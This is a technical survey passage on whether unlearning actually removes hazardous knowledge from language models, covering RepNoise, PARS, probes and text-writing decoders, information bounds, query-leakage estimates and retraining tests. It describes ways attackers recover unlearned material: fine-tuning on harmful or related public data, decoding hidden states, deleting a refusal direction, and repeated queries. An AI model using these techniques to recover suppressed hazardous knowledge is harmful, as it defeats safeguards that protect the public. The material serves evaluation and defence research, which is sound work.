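RMU's authors did not claim to reduce mutual information. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, do make that claim for their method, RepNoise, and they aim it at attackers who fine-tune the model. The loss is

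L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model working. L_harmful is the prediction loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting them. The new part is the noise term,

L_noise = KL( p(z|x) ‖ Gaussian noise )

which measures how far p(z|x), the distribution of hidden states for a harmful text x, is from pure noise. Bottleneck training uses the same kind of term to limit I(X; Z).

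A theorem is meant to connect this to fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the released weights, θ* the weights that the attacker wants to reach, and L the loss on the attacker's data. Rosati and colleagues start from an existing formula for the probability that training gets from θ₀ to θ*, which they simplify to

p ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) · ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L dt) dθ

The first factor depends on the difference in loss between the two points. The second sums over all paths between them, giving less weight to those with large gradients. According to the theorem, this probability is smallest for the released weights that minimise I(X; Z).

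Deriving this formula requires some strong assumptions. Rosati and colleagues drop the terms for the randomness of training. They also set to zero a term for how gradients spread out or converge along a path, although they concede that it might play a major role.

In the proof, a higher starting loss L(θ₀) is supposed to lower the probability through both factors, but in the formula as printed, it increases the first factor. The proof also assumes that a higher loss means less information about the correct output. The model that always picks the letter after the correct one is a counterexample, since it has a very high loss but full information. A high loss also doesn't guarantee large gradients, because a loss surface can be both high and flat. Even if the theorem were sound, it would only identify the best starting point, not the minimum number of updates for an attack, which a certificate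 against fine-tuning must give.

The implementation also departs from the theory. A language model computes one hidden state for each text, so p(z|x) is a single point and its divergence from Gaussian noise is infinite. Rosati and colleagues therefore replace the KL term with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of samples and is zero when they come from the same distribution. They use it to compare the hidden states for a batch of harmful texts with a batch of random noise vectors. This makes the hidden states look like noise as a group, but it doesn't make them independent of the text. For example, if someone assigned each of a million texts its own vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the vectors would look like noise as a group even though each one would identify its text.

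RepNoise also does not cover every token. Its training data pairs each harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal, and the method exempts the tokens that the two versions share, including the question. The hidden states for the question can therefore keep all the information about it, and so about the answer.

The experiments are more impressive than the theory. The team attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers on subjects such as violent crime and animal abuse. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table shows average scores after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at two learning rates (the size of each update):

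| Defence | Before the attack | After, lower learning rate | After, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Raising the loss on harmful text | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| The same, plus training on harmless text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The third row is RepNoise without the noise term, so the noise term accounts for nearly all the difference. The defended model lost only about one percentage point on a general knowledge test, and it learned five harmless tasks as well as the original model did. The defence had to change the early layers to work. When the team froze the first ten or so during the defence, the same attack at the lower learning rate brought the harmfulness score to 0.73.

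In these main tests, the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker. When Rosati and colleagues withheld a whole category of harm from the defence and attacked with 1,000 examples of it, scores stayed at or below 0.14. But the defence failed against a different collection of harmful questions, and training it on harmful questions gave no protection against fine-tuning for toxic text. They also report that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the defence. Attacks in later evaluations overcame RepNoise.

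It is also unclear how much these results reflect a loss of knowledge. Llama-2-7B-chat normally refuses harmful requests, and the attack teaches it to comply, so a low score may mean that the model still refuses or has become incoherent. To test whether information had been removed, the team trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless examples. The probes were less accurate on the defended model than on the original, and fine-tuning on harmful data did not restore their accuracy. But this tests whether the model can recognise the topic of a text, which it can do without knowing any dangerous answers.

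### PARS

Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS) targets what a decoder can extract. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed it after their probes had recovered answers from the hidden states of unlearned models. It is a form of adversarial censoring in which the critics write text, with one critic at each of several layers. The objective is

min over θ: L_forget + α · L_retain − (β/k) · Σ min over φ of L_probe(θ, φ)

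The sum runs over k layers. L_probe is the average log-loss of a probe with weights φ that predicts the next token of the forget text from one layer's hidden states. The inner minimum is the loss of the best probe at that layer. Because of the minus sign, training changes the model so that even this probe predicts poorly. For L_forget, the team used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an existing method that makes the forget text less probable than it was under the original model. L_retain is the usual prediction loss on the retain set.

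The last term in effect penalizes usable information. The log-loss of the best predictor that ignores the hidden state doesn't depend on the model, so raising the best probe's loss lowers usable information by the same amount. PARS is therefore the only one of the three objectives that directly targets a quantity that can distinguish a model that encodes an answer from one that doesn't.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. MUSE-News asks models to forget BBC news articles, and TOFU asks them to forget the biographies of invented authors. After unlearning, the team fine-tuned each model for 75 updates on a small part of the forget set to see how much came back. One of the comparison methods was SAM, a version of NPO designed to withstand this kind of relearning. All the scores below are out of 100, and lower is better:

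| Test | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, word-for-word recall, before relearning | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| MUSE, word-for-word recall, after relearning | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| MUSE, questions about the articles, before | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE, questions about the articles, after | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| TOFU, questions about the authors, before | 18.6 | not tested | 13.0 |
| TOFU, questions about the authors, after | 20.4 | not tested | 20.4 |

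On MUSE, PARS clearly slowed the return of word-for-word recall, though recall still rose quickly, from 0.9 to 26.8 in 75 updates. PARS helped less on questions about the articles. On TOFU, PARS started ahead of NPO but lost its entire lead after relearning.

The paper's text claims more than its tables support. It says that after relearning, the two MUSE measures were 61% and 19% lower than with SAM, but the tables imply 35% and 10%. It also calls the forgetting on TOFU perfect, although the score was still 13.0, down from 26.7 before unlearning.

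An attacker could recover much of the material without relearning, using only queries to the model. When the team sampled up to 64 answers to each MUSE question, PARS had a leakage score of 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the model before unlearning. The attacker would still have to work out which answer was right.

PARS did better than RMU on every measure of forgetting on TOFU, including after relearning (20.4 against 26.4). This suggests that targeting what a probe can read is more effective than moving hidden states to a random place. But the team did not test PARS on WMDP. A method that makes specific texts, such as news articles and invented biographies, harder to recite may work less well on biology that a model has learned from thousands of sources.

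### How close each objective comes to a certificate

None of the three objectives yields a certificate, though they fall short for different reasons.

A developer could make RMU exact by adding a classifier that recognises hazardous prompts and a line of code that replaces their hidden states with c·u. The later layers would then have zero information about the content of any prompt the classifier catches. But anyone who downloads the model can delete this filter. Training the weights to imitate the filter makes its effect harder to remove, but the imitation is only approximate, so the proof of zero information no longer applies.

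RepNoise would need the model to add random noise to its hidden states each time it runs. The KL term would then be an upper bound on I(X; Z), as in bottleneck training. The bound would cover only the hidden states that receive noise, and an attacker with the weights could switch the noise off.

PARS comes closest, because usable information can be estimated with a known margin of error. Each of its probes is a single matrix that turns a hidden state into logits, like the last step of the model itself. For a frozen model, finding the best such matrix is a convex problem, with no false optima where the search could get stuck. A developer could therefore find the best probe after training, which is not possible with a multi-layer critic. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not compute a bound of this kind.

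Sample size would be an obstacle. Suppose a developer wanted to certify how much linear decoders can learn about the answers to the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. In the error bound that Xu and colleagues proved for usable information, the term that depends only on sample size is about 1 bit, at 95% confidence and with no predictor assigning a probability below 1%. A second term, for the flexibility of the decoders, adds to this. By Fano's inequality, a leak of 1 bit about a four-option answer is compatible with 81% accuracy, so the certificate could not rule out an attacker reaching that accuracy even if the best probe found nothing.

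A larger set of questions would shrink the margin, but the certificate would still cover only decoders that apply one matrix to one layer. The model's remaining layers are a more powerful decoder, and any attacker with the weights also has those layers.

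## Information that stays in hidden states after unlearning

Most tests of unlearning measure only a model's outputs. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, treats about 25% accuracy on WMDP as the ideal result. But a model can score that low while its hidden states still hold the answers, and anyone with the weights can compute these states. Nikolaou and colleagues note that outsiders might also obtain the states from a hosted model, for instance through a leaked cache or an API that exposes them.

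### Directions that do not affect the output

Adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves the probabilities of its next token unchanged. Imagine a model with only two tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b:

logit of token 1 = 2a + 5b

logit of token 2 = −a + 5b

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is 3a. The model could use b to store the answer to a question without affecting anything it writes.

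Ordinary models have hidden-state directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2's output matrix turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured how strongly the matrix responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, and found that the response is almost zero for about a dozen of them. Some of GPT-2's neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

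Hidden states can also encode information along a direction that the output layer doesn't yet read. Early in Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could be used to detect from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that a probe and an output layer can give different results because they read the hidden state along different directions.

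Unlearning methods that only target how the model itself reads an answer from its hidden states may leave the answer in those states. The method in *TULIP* (2026) finds the layer where an answer forms and removes the alignment between that layer's hidden state and the output layer's vector for the answer. This should stop later layers from producing the answer, but a probe might still find it along another direction in the hidden state.

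### Bounds on what stays and what shows

Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let S be the sensitive variable, such as the correct answer, and v a direction of length one. They write the hidden state as

Z = average + (m + ζ) · v + ξ

Here m is the average position along v of the hidden states that share a value of S, ζ is the variation around m, and ξ is the part of the hidden state in the other directions. Let κ measure how much v affects the output, so that moving one unit along v changes every logit by the same amount, plus or minus at most κ. In the two-token example, κ is zero for the direction of b.

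The theorem assumes that ζ follows a bell curve with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of both S and the context C. In bits, its two bounds are

I(S; Z) ≥ ½ log₂(1 + N(m)/τ²)

I(S; next token | C) ≤ 1.44 · κ² · Var(m)

N(m) is the entropy power of m, which equals its variance if m is also Gaussian. Suppose it is, with variance 15, and that τ² = 1 and κ = 0.01. The hidden state then contains at least 2 bits of information about S, while the next token reveals at most about 0.002 bits. Only the second bound depends on the output matrix, so a developer could reduce that bound to zero by changing the matrix, without removing any information from the hidden state.

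However, no ordinary language model satisfies the assumption about C. The model computes its hidden state from the context with fixed weights, so C and S determine ζ and ξ exactly. ζ can then be independent of C and S only if it is constant, but the theorem requires ζ to vary.

In its current form, the second bound also doesn't measure unlearning. Given the context C, the only uncertainty left in the next token comes from random sampling, which is independent of S. I(S; next token | C) is therefore zero for every model, including one that answers every question correctly.

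Most of the result survives if C is dropped. Suppose only that ζ and ξ are independent of S, which means that hidden states scatter around their averages in the same way whatever the answer is. The scatter can now come from differences between questions that share an answer, so it no longer conflicts with fixed weights. The first bound still holds, and the same proof gives

I(S; next token) ≤ 1.44 · κ² · Var(m)

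Real hidden states may fit this weaker assumption only roughly.

The first bound is also uninformative when S has a limited number of possible values, as exam answers do. In that case m has a limited number of values too, so its entropy power is zero and the bound guarantees only that the information is at least zero. A direct calculation shows that the gap between hidden state and output exists for exam answers as well. Suppose that two equally likely answers put m at +3 and −3, with τ² still at 1. Guessing the answer from the sign of the position along v is wrong only 0.13% of the time, so the hidden state has at least 0.98 bits of information about the answer. With κ at 0.01, the next token carries at most 0.0013 bits.

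The output bound covers only a sampled token. An attacker who sees exact logits could learn much more, since in the two-token example b shifts both logits by 5b. Even the probabilities can reveal a lot when κ is above zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites several studies in which researchers trained systems to recover a model's input text from its output probabilities.

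### Decoders that write text

The theorem shows that information can stay hidden in a model this way, but not that unlearning methods cause this. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore froze several unlearned models and trained a separate decoder on each layer. Each decoder is a single matrix, like the probes in PARS. It starts as a copy of the model's output matrix and generates its answer one token at a time. The team trained the decoders on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested them on the other 20%.

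| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods tested | How the team scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News, BBC articles | Llama-2-7B | 5 | Overlap with the correct text |
| WMDP biology, as open questions | Zephyr-7B | 4 | Grade from another language model |

One MUSE question asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Three models, unlearned with NPO and two of its variants, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three. For a model trained with PARS, the decoder produced text about Silicon Valley.

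On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods left more information in the hidden states than the models' answers showed. On MUSE, the models recited almost nothing word for word, but decoders at several layers recovered a significant amount of the articles.

RMU had looked like the safest method on WMDP. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods, and it had passed Li and colleagues' linear-probe test. However, the text-writing decoders revealed more leakage from RMU than from the other two methods. Models trained with those two methods also leaked information, although their own written answers had revealed almost nothing.

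Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a model can fail a multiple-choice test just because unlearning has disturbed how it ranks a few letters at one position. Their decoders are no more complex than a linear probe, since each applies one matrix to one layer. But they are trained on every token of an answer, and when generating text they can use the hidden states that follow the words already produced. A probe's result therefore depends on what researchers train it to predict as well as on its mathematical form.

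The experiments don't show that the theorem's mechanism is responsible. The theorem is about the final hidden state and the output matrix, but much of the leakage was in earlier layers, and the layers in between could discard an answer in many other ways.

### What a probe can prove

A probe's loss, like the critic's loss in adversarial training, gives only a lower bound on the information in a hidden state. Researchers can therefore use a probe to show that information remains, but not to prove that it has been removed. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

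The obvious objection is that a powerful probe may learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. Their remedy is a control task. In a test of grammar, for example, a researcher gives each word a random part of speech and trains the same probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is

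selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the hidden states encode. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer ones at identifying parts of speech, but more selective, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were random.

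Pimentel and colleagues reply that the objection relies on a distinction between a probe that learns the task and a hidden state that encodes it, which does not exist in terms of mutual information. They suggest measuring how much information the hidden state adds to a simpler source, such as the word by itself. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states gave higher estimates than this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

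*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control task measures how much a probe learns on its own. It describes a probe that reached 74% accuracy on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little on its own. Accuracy on random labels may not come entirely from the probe, because hidden states that identify the word make its label easier to learn.

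The reply from Pimentel and colleagues is not enough for unlearning. An untrained network can have full mutual information about the answers, so the test should be whether the model makes them easier to extract than they would otherwise be. Testing the probe on new questions addresses part of the objection, but it also makes random labels less useful as a control, because no probe can predict the answers to new questions if every question gets its own random answer.

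A decoder could still learn related facts from its training questions. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the 80/20 split was random, the decoders trained on roughly 16 of the 20 questions about each author, and some of those may have helped with the other four. Keeping all the questions about each author on the same side of the split would prevent this. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests of unlearning add information to the model, which then can't be distinguished from what was there before. It recommends that tests add as little information as possible.

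*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), an earlier study, shows how hard probe results can be to interpret. It tested a version of Llama-2 that developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On easy questions, probes were about as accurate on this model as on the original, which suggests that unlearning had removed little. But both sets of probes were clearly more accurate than the original model's own answers. Either those answers did not reflect all the information in the model's hidden states, or the probes had learned some of the task from their examples. The study also used probes that find a direction in the hidden states without labels. They needed labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "correct", so the labels added at most one bit of information.

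The most direct control is to run the same probe on a model that never learned the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results show that decoders can produce the answers, but not how much of this success comes from the models' original training.

### Comparing each layer with a retrained model

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, build this comparison into their audit. They work with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Let Y record whether an image belongs to the forget set, and let I_u, I_r and I_o be the mutual information between Y and one layer's hidden state in the unlearned, retrained and original models. The information difference index (IDI) is

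IDI = Σ (I_u − I_r) / Σ (I_o − I_r)

with both sums running over the layers. An IDI of 1 means that the unlearned model has as much information as the original, and 0 means that it has as much as the retrained one. A negative value means that it has less than the retrained one.

To show why the index is needed, the team devised a deliberately superficial method. They took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained only its last layer to match the original model's output with the forgotten class ruled out. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in a small network, where suppressing a feature changes the output stage but not the part that computes the hidden state.

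This took 6.2 seconds. The resulting model never recognised the forgotten class and kept its accuracy on the others. In a standard test that tries to tell whether an image was in the training data, it came closer to the retrained model than any of five published methods. Its IDI was 1.000:

| Method | Time | Test accuracy | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 155 minutes | 95.6% | 0 |
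| Last layer only | 6 seconds | 95.2% | 1.000 |
| SALUN | 3.5 minutes | 95.4% | 0.936 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.0 minutes | 93.1% | 0.334 |
| COLA | 4.9 minutes | 95.4% | 0.010 |

SALUN, a published method, updates only selected weights. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. COLA, the team's own method, packs the hidden states of each retained class close together so that those of the forgotten images fall among them.

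Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the remaining information was usable. They froze the earlier layers of each model and trained a new last layer on a random 2% of the data. With SALUN and two other methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 82%. It reached at most 41% with the retrained model, whose earlier layers had never been trained on that class. General visual features and the new training data could therefore account for up to half of the 82%, so not all of it is evidence of leftover knowledge.

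An IDI of zero does not prove that unlearning removed the information. The team estimates each mutual information by training a network, which gives a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. Adding the differences across layers can also hide information that remains. If an unlearned model has 0.05 bits more than the retrained model at one layer, 0.05 bits less at another, and the same amount at every other layer, its IDI is zero despite the excess at the first layer.

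The IDI probably measures usable information, although it is defined in terms of mutual information. A network with random weights had an IDI of −1.281, implying much less information than the retrained model. But a random network that gives every image its own hidden state has full mutual information with Y, so the trained estimator must have missed information it could not easily extract. This makes the index more relevant to unlearning, but it also makes the result depend on the estimator.

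Retraining a large language model from scratch to serve as the reference is usually too expensive, so Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model instead. They acknowledge that a score of zero then no longer means complete removal.

### Removed and residual information

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a language model with itself before and after unlearning. Let B and U be its hidden states for the same text before and after, and let Y again record whether the text belongs to the forget set. Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the information about Y into parts that only one source has, a part that both share, and a part that becomes available only when the two are combined. In particular,

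I(Y; B) = removed + residual

The removed part is present only in B, while the residual part is present in both. For example, suppose Y is evenly split between two values and the original hidden state always reveals it. If the unlearned hidden state reveals Y for a random half of the texts and nothing for the rest, then 0.5 bits are removed and 0.5 bits are residual.

To estimate the residual part, the team trains one linear probe on each model's final hidden layer. Both probes predict Y, and a penalty pushes them to give the same probability for the same text. The entropy of Y minus their average loss is the residual score. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, where "forget quality" measures how closely the model resembles one trained without the forget set:

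| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | not given |

The retrained model, which serves as a control, scores close to zero, so the probes did not learn to recognise the forget set by themselves.

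Removed and residual information should add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model, so the sum should be the same for every method. The estimates are inconsistent with this, as their sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This spread of 0.26 bits is almost as large as the spread in the residual scores, so small differences in those scores between methods mean little.

RMU has the lowest residual score here, but it leaked badly in the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues. The residual score is based on a linear probe at the final layer that detects whether a text belongs to the forget set, while Reisizadeh and colleagues used decoders at every layer to recover the answer to a question. Only the second test is close to what an attacker wants. RMU's low score is also surprising because RMU pulls the hidden states for all forget text towards one point, which should make that text easier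 to recognise.

Goel and colleagues found that their residual score correlated with the success of two attacks on unlearned models. One attack fine-tuned the models on a few harmless examples, and the other deleted a direction associated with refusal from their hidden states. Across three families of models, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for deleting the refusal direction. A common test for memorised training data had a weaker correlation in every case, from 0.24 to 0.51. The score is a useful warning sign, but even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in attack success unexplained.

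They describe the residual score as a lower bound on the shared information, so a low score may only reflect weak probes. A score approaching zero therefore can't certify unlearning, although they suggest it might.

The version of Fano's inequality that they print does not help either. In bits, it is

error ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − 1) / 1

A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so the right-hand side of the printed inequality is never above zero, and the inequality gives no useful bound on the error rate or on the information in the hidden state. The binary form, h(error) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y; Z), can give one. If a probe is right 86% of the time on an evenly split label, the binary form implies that the hidden state has at least 0.42 bits of information about the label.

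### How many queries an attacker needs

Someone who can only send prompts might still collect a small leak over many replies. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a minimum for the number of queries N:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

I is the most information, in bits, that one reply can give about the secret, and ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. If a reply leaks at most 0.01 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of 665 queries.

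The formula fails for some secrets. If the secret is a yes or a no and one reply reveals it, I is 1 bit, and the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for a 1% chance of failure, although one is enough. For an evenly split yes-or-no secret, binary Fano gives a correct minimum of (1 − h(ε)) / I, which is 92 queries at 0.01 bits each for the same chance of failure.

For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive

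N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

With a 1% chance of failure, this implies the shorter formula once K exceeds about 200. It is also much stronger for long secrets. For example, if the secret is a random 12-digit number and each reply leaks at most 0.01 bits, the attacker needs at least 3,800 queries.

The limit I has to hold whatever the attacker already knows. Asking whether the secret is one particular number reveals almost nothing when there are a trillion candidates, but one bit when only two are left.

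The same reasoning applies to the model whose two possible answers were at +3 and −3. If each token it writes reveals at most 0.0013 bits, an attacker who sees only the text needs at least about 700 tokens to identify the answer with 99% confidence, while one who can read the hidden state needs to read it only once. Seven hundred tokens is a page or two of text, so even a very small leak per token may offer little protection.

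Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven language models. One of the tasks was to make a model reproduce an unlearned article from its title alone. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was nearly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Across all the tasks, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Hiding logits and reasoning therefore considerably increases the number of queries needed to attack a hosted model.

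Developers can't use these measurements to certify a safe number of queries. The team estimated the leak with trained networks that give lower bounds, so the real leak may be larger and an attacker may need fewer queries than estimated. A developer who used such an estimate to limit each user's queries might set the limit too high, and attackers could also combine replies from several accounts.

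## Information that stays in the weights

After unlearning, an attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model until it answers hazardous questions again. This alone doesn't show that the answers stayed in the weights, because the model may have learned them afresh if the attacker trained on the answers themselves. If fine-tuning only brought out answers that the model still had, unlearning never removed them.

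Quick relearning is some evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version without some of its rules. When they trained on the full grammar again, they relearned many of the missing rules much faster than a network starting from random weights. This advantage disappeared after long enough training on the restricted version.

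A model can also stop answering questions about a fact while keeping most of what it learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked the probability a model assigned to a statement of each fact as the model learned other facts. Facts learned from repeated statements kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability, even when the model could no longer answer any test question about them.

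For large language models, the speed of relearning is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that there is no reliable baseline for how long relearning should take if the knowledge is really gone. Some defences also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge.

### Testing with held-out facts

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model only on facts left out of the fine-tuning. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help in working out when Pac-Man came out. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the unlearned model on 80% of them, and test it on the other 20%. If the model can date Pac-Man only after fine-tuning on the other facts, the date must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

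They used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. The model had learned three of these sets in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text:

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions from subjects with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
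| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented names | Fine-tuning |

Many WMDP questions test the same fact or skill, so training on some would have taught the model the answers to others. Deeb and Roger aggressively filtered out these overlapping questions.

The study tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set), and training on incorrect answers. It limited each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format.

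RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy considerably, and training on incorrect answers lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level for all three pretraining datasets. Deeb and Roger summarise this as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on these datasets.

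This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 36%. An 88% recovery rate would then mean a score of about 62%, which preserves roughly 81% of the original model's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there.

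Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the unlearned material. They also tested RepNoise and, after a wider search over training settings, recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained it. They taught the model the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

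### Facts learned by fine-tuning

On the Random Birthdays dataset, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of about 25%, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything that the test can detect.

This dataset also has the clearest control. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, so the supplied birthdays gave little or no help with the others. The excess over the 25% expected by chance may come from reporting the best of several results. The other datasets had no comparable model that had never learned the facts, so the claim that those facts are independent depends on how Deeb and Roger selected them.

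An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and with that version the test did recover the forgotten information. Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake after a conference reviewer's question, and the result changed. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. But the birthdays are also random, unlike the facts in the other datasets, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

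Success at removing invented facts is weak evidence that a method can remove what a model learned in pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge usually comes from. TOFU has the same weakness.

### What zero information in the weights would guarantee

The data processing inequality does not protect a hidden state against fine-tuning, but it does apply to the weights, because fine-tuning starts from them. Let S be the held-out answers, T the facts that the attacker supplies, θ the released weights and θ′ the weights after fine-tuning. The attacker computes θ′ from θ, T and random choices such as the order of the training examples, so

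I(S; θ′, T) ≤ I(S; θ, T) = I(S; T) + I(S; θ | T)

The term I(S; T) measures how much the supplied facts reveal about the held-out answers, and it is zero if the two are independent. The term I(S; θ | T) measures how much more the weights reveal to someone who already has those facts. If both terms are zero, the fine-tuned model can only guess at the held-out answers, whatever optimiser the attacker uses and however long training lasts.

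Deeb and Roger define complete removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer to a question. A real answer isn't random, so they ask what would have happened if it had been different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

This definition is slightly too weak for their own test because it considers one answer at a time. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of two invented countries has Arden or Belford as its capital, and the unlearned weights record only whether the two capitals have the same name. The weights then contain no information about either capital alone, but an attacker who already knows one can work out the other. The guarantee therefore requires I(S; θ | T) = 0, where T must include everything else the attacker knows.

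The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who supplies the held-out answers. The attacker can fine-tune the model on those answers to teach them again, and having zero information about them in the weights does not determine how many updates that takes.

Nobody can calculate I(S; θ | T) for an ordinary language model, since that would require knowing how its weights would have turned out if the facts had been different. The surest way to make it zero is never to train on the facts. If a model has already learned them, the retraining test, like a probe, can show that information remains but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger note that the retraining test might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also requires independent facts, so it is hard to apply to a broad ability such as programming.

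### Relearning from other text

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether public information is enough. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found related articles online, and had a language model write paragraphs of general background from them. None of these paragraphs directly answered a test question. They then fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on the paragraphs and asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies, giving higher scores to more relevant ones. The original model averaged 5.92:

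| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Some of this recovery may be only a return to fluent writing about biology, because relevance raises the grades. The team's experiment on TOFU is easier to interpret. They fine-tuned unlearned models on text about TOFU's invented authors that left out a particular book by each one, then checked whether the models could name that book. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but became harder as unlearning went further.

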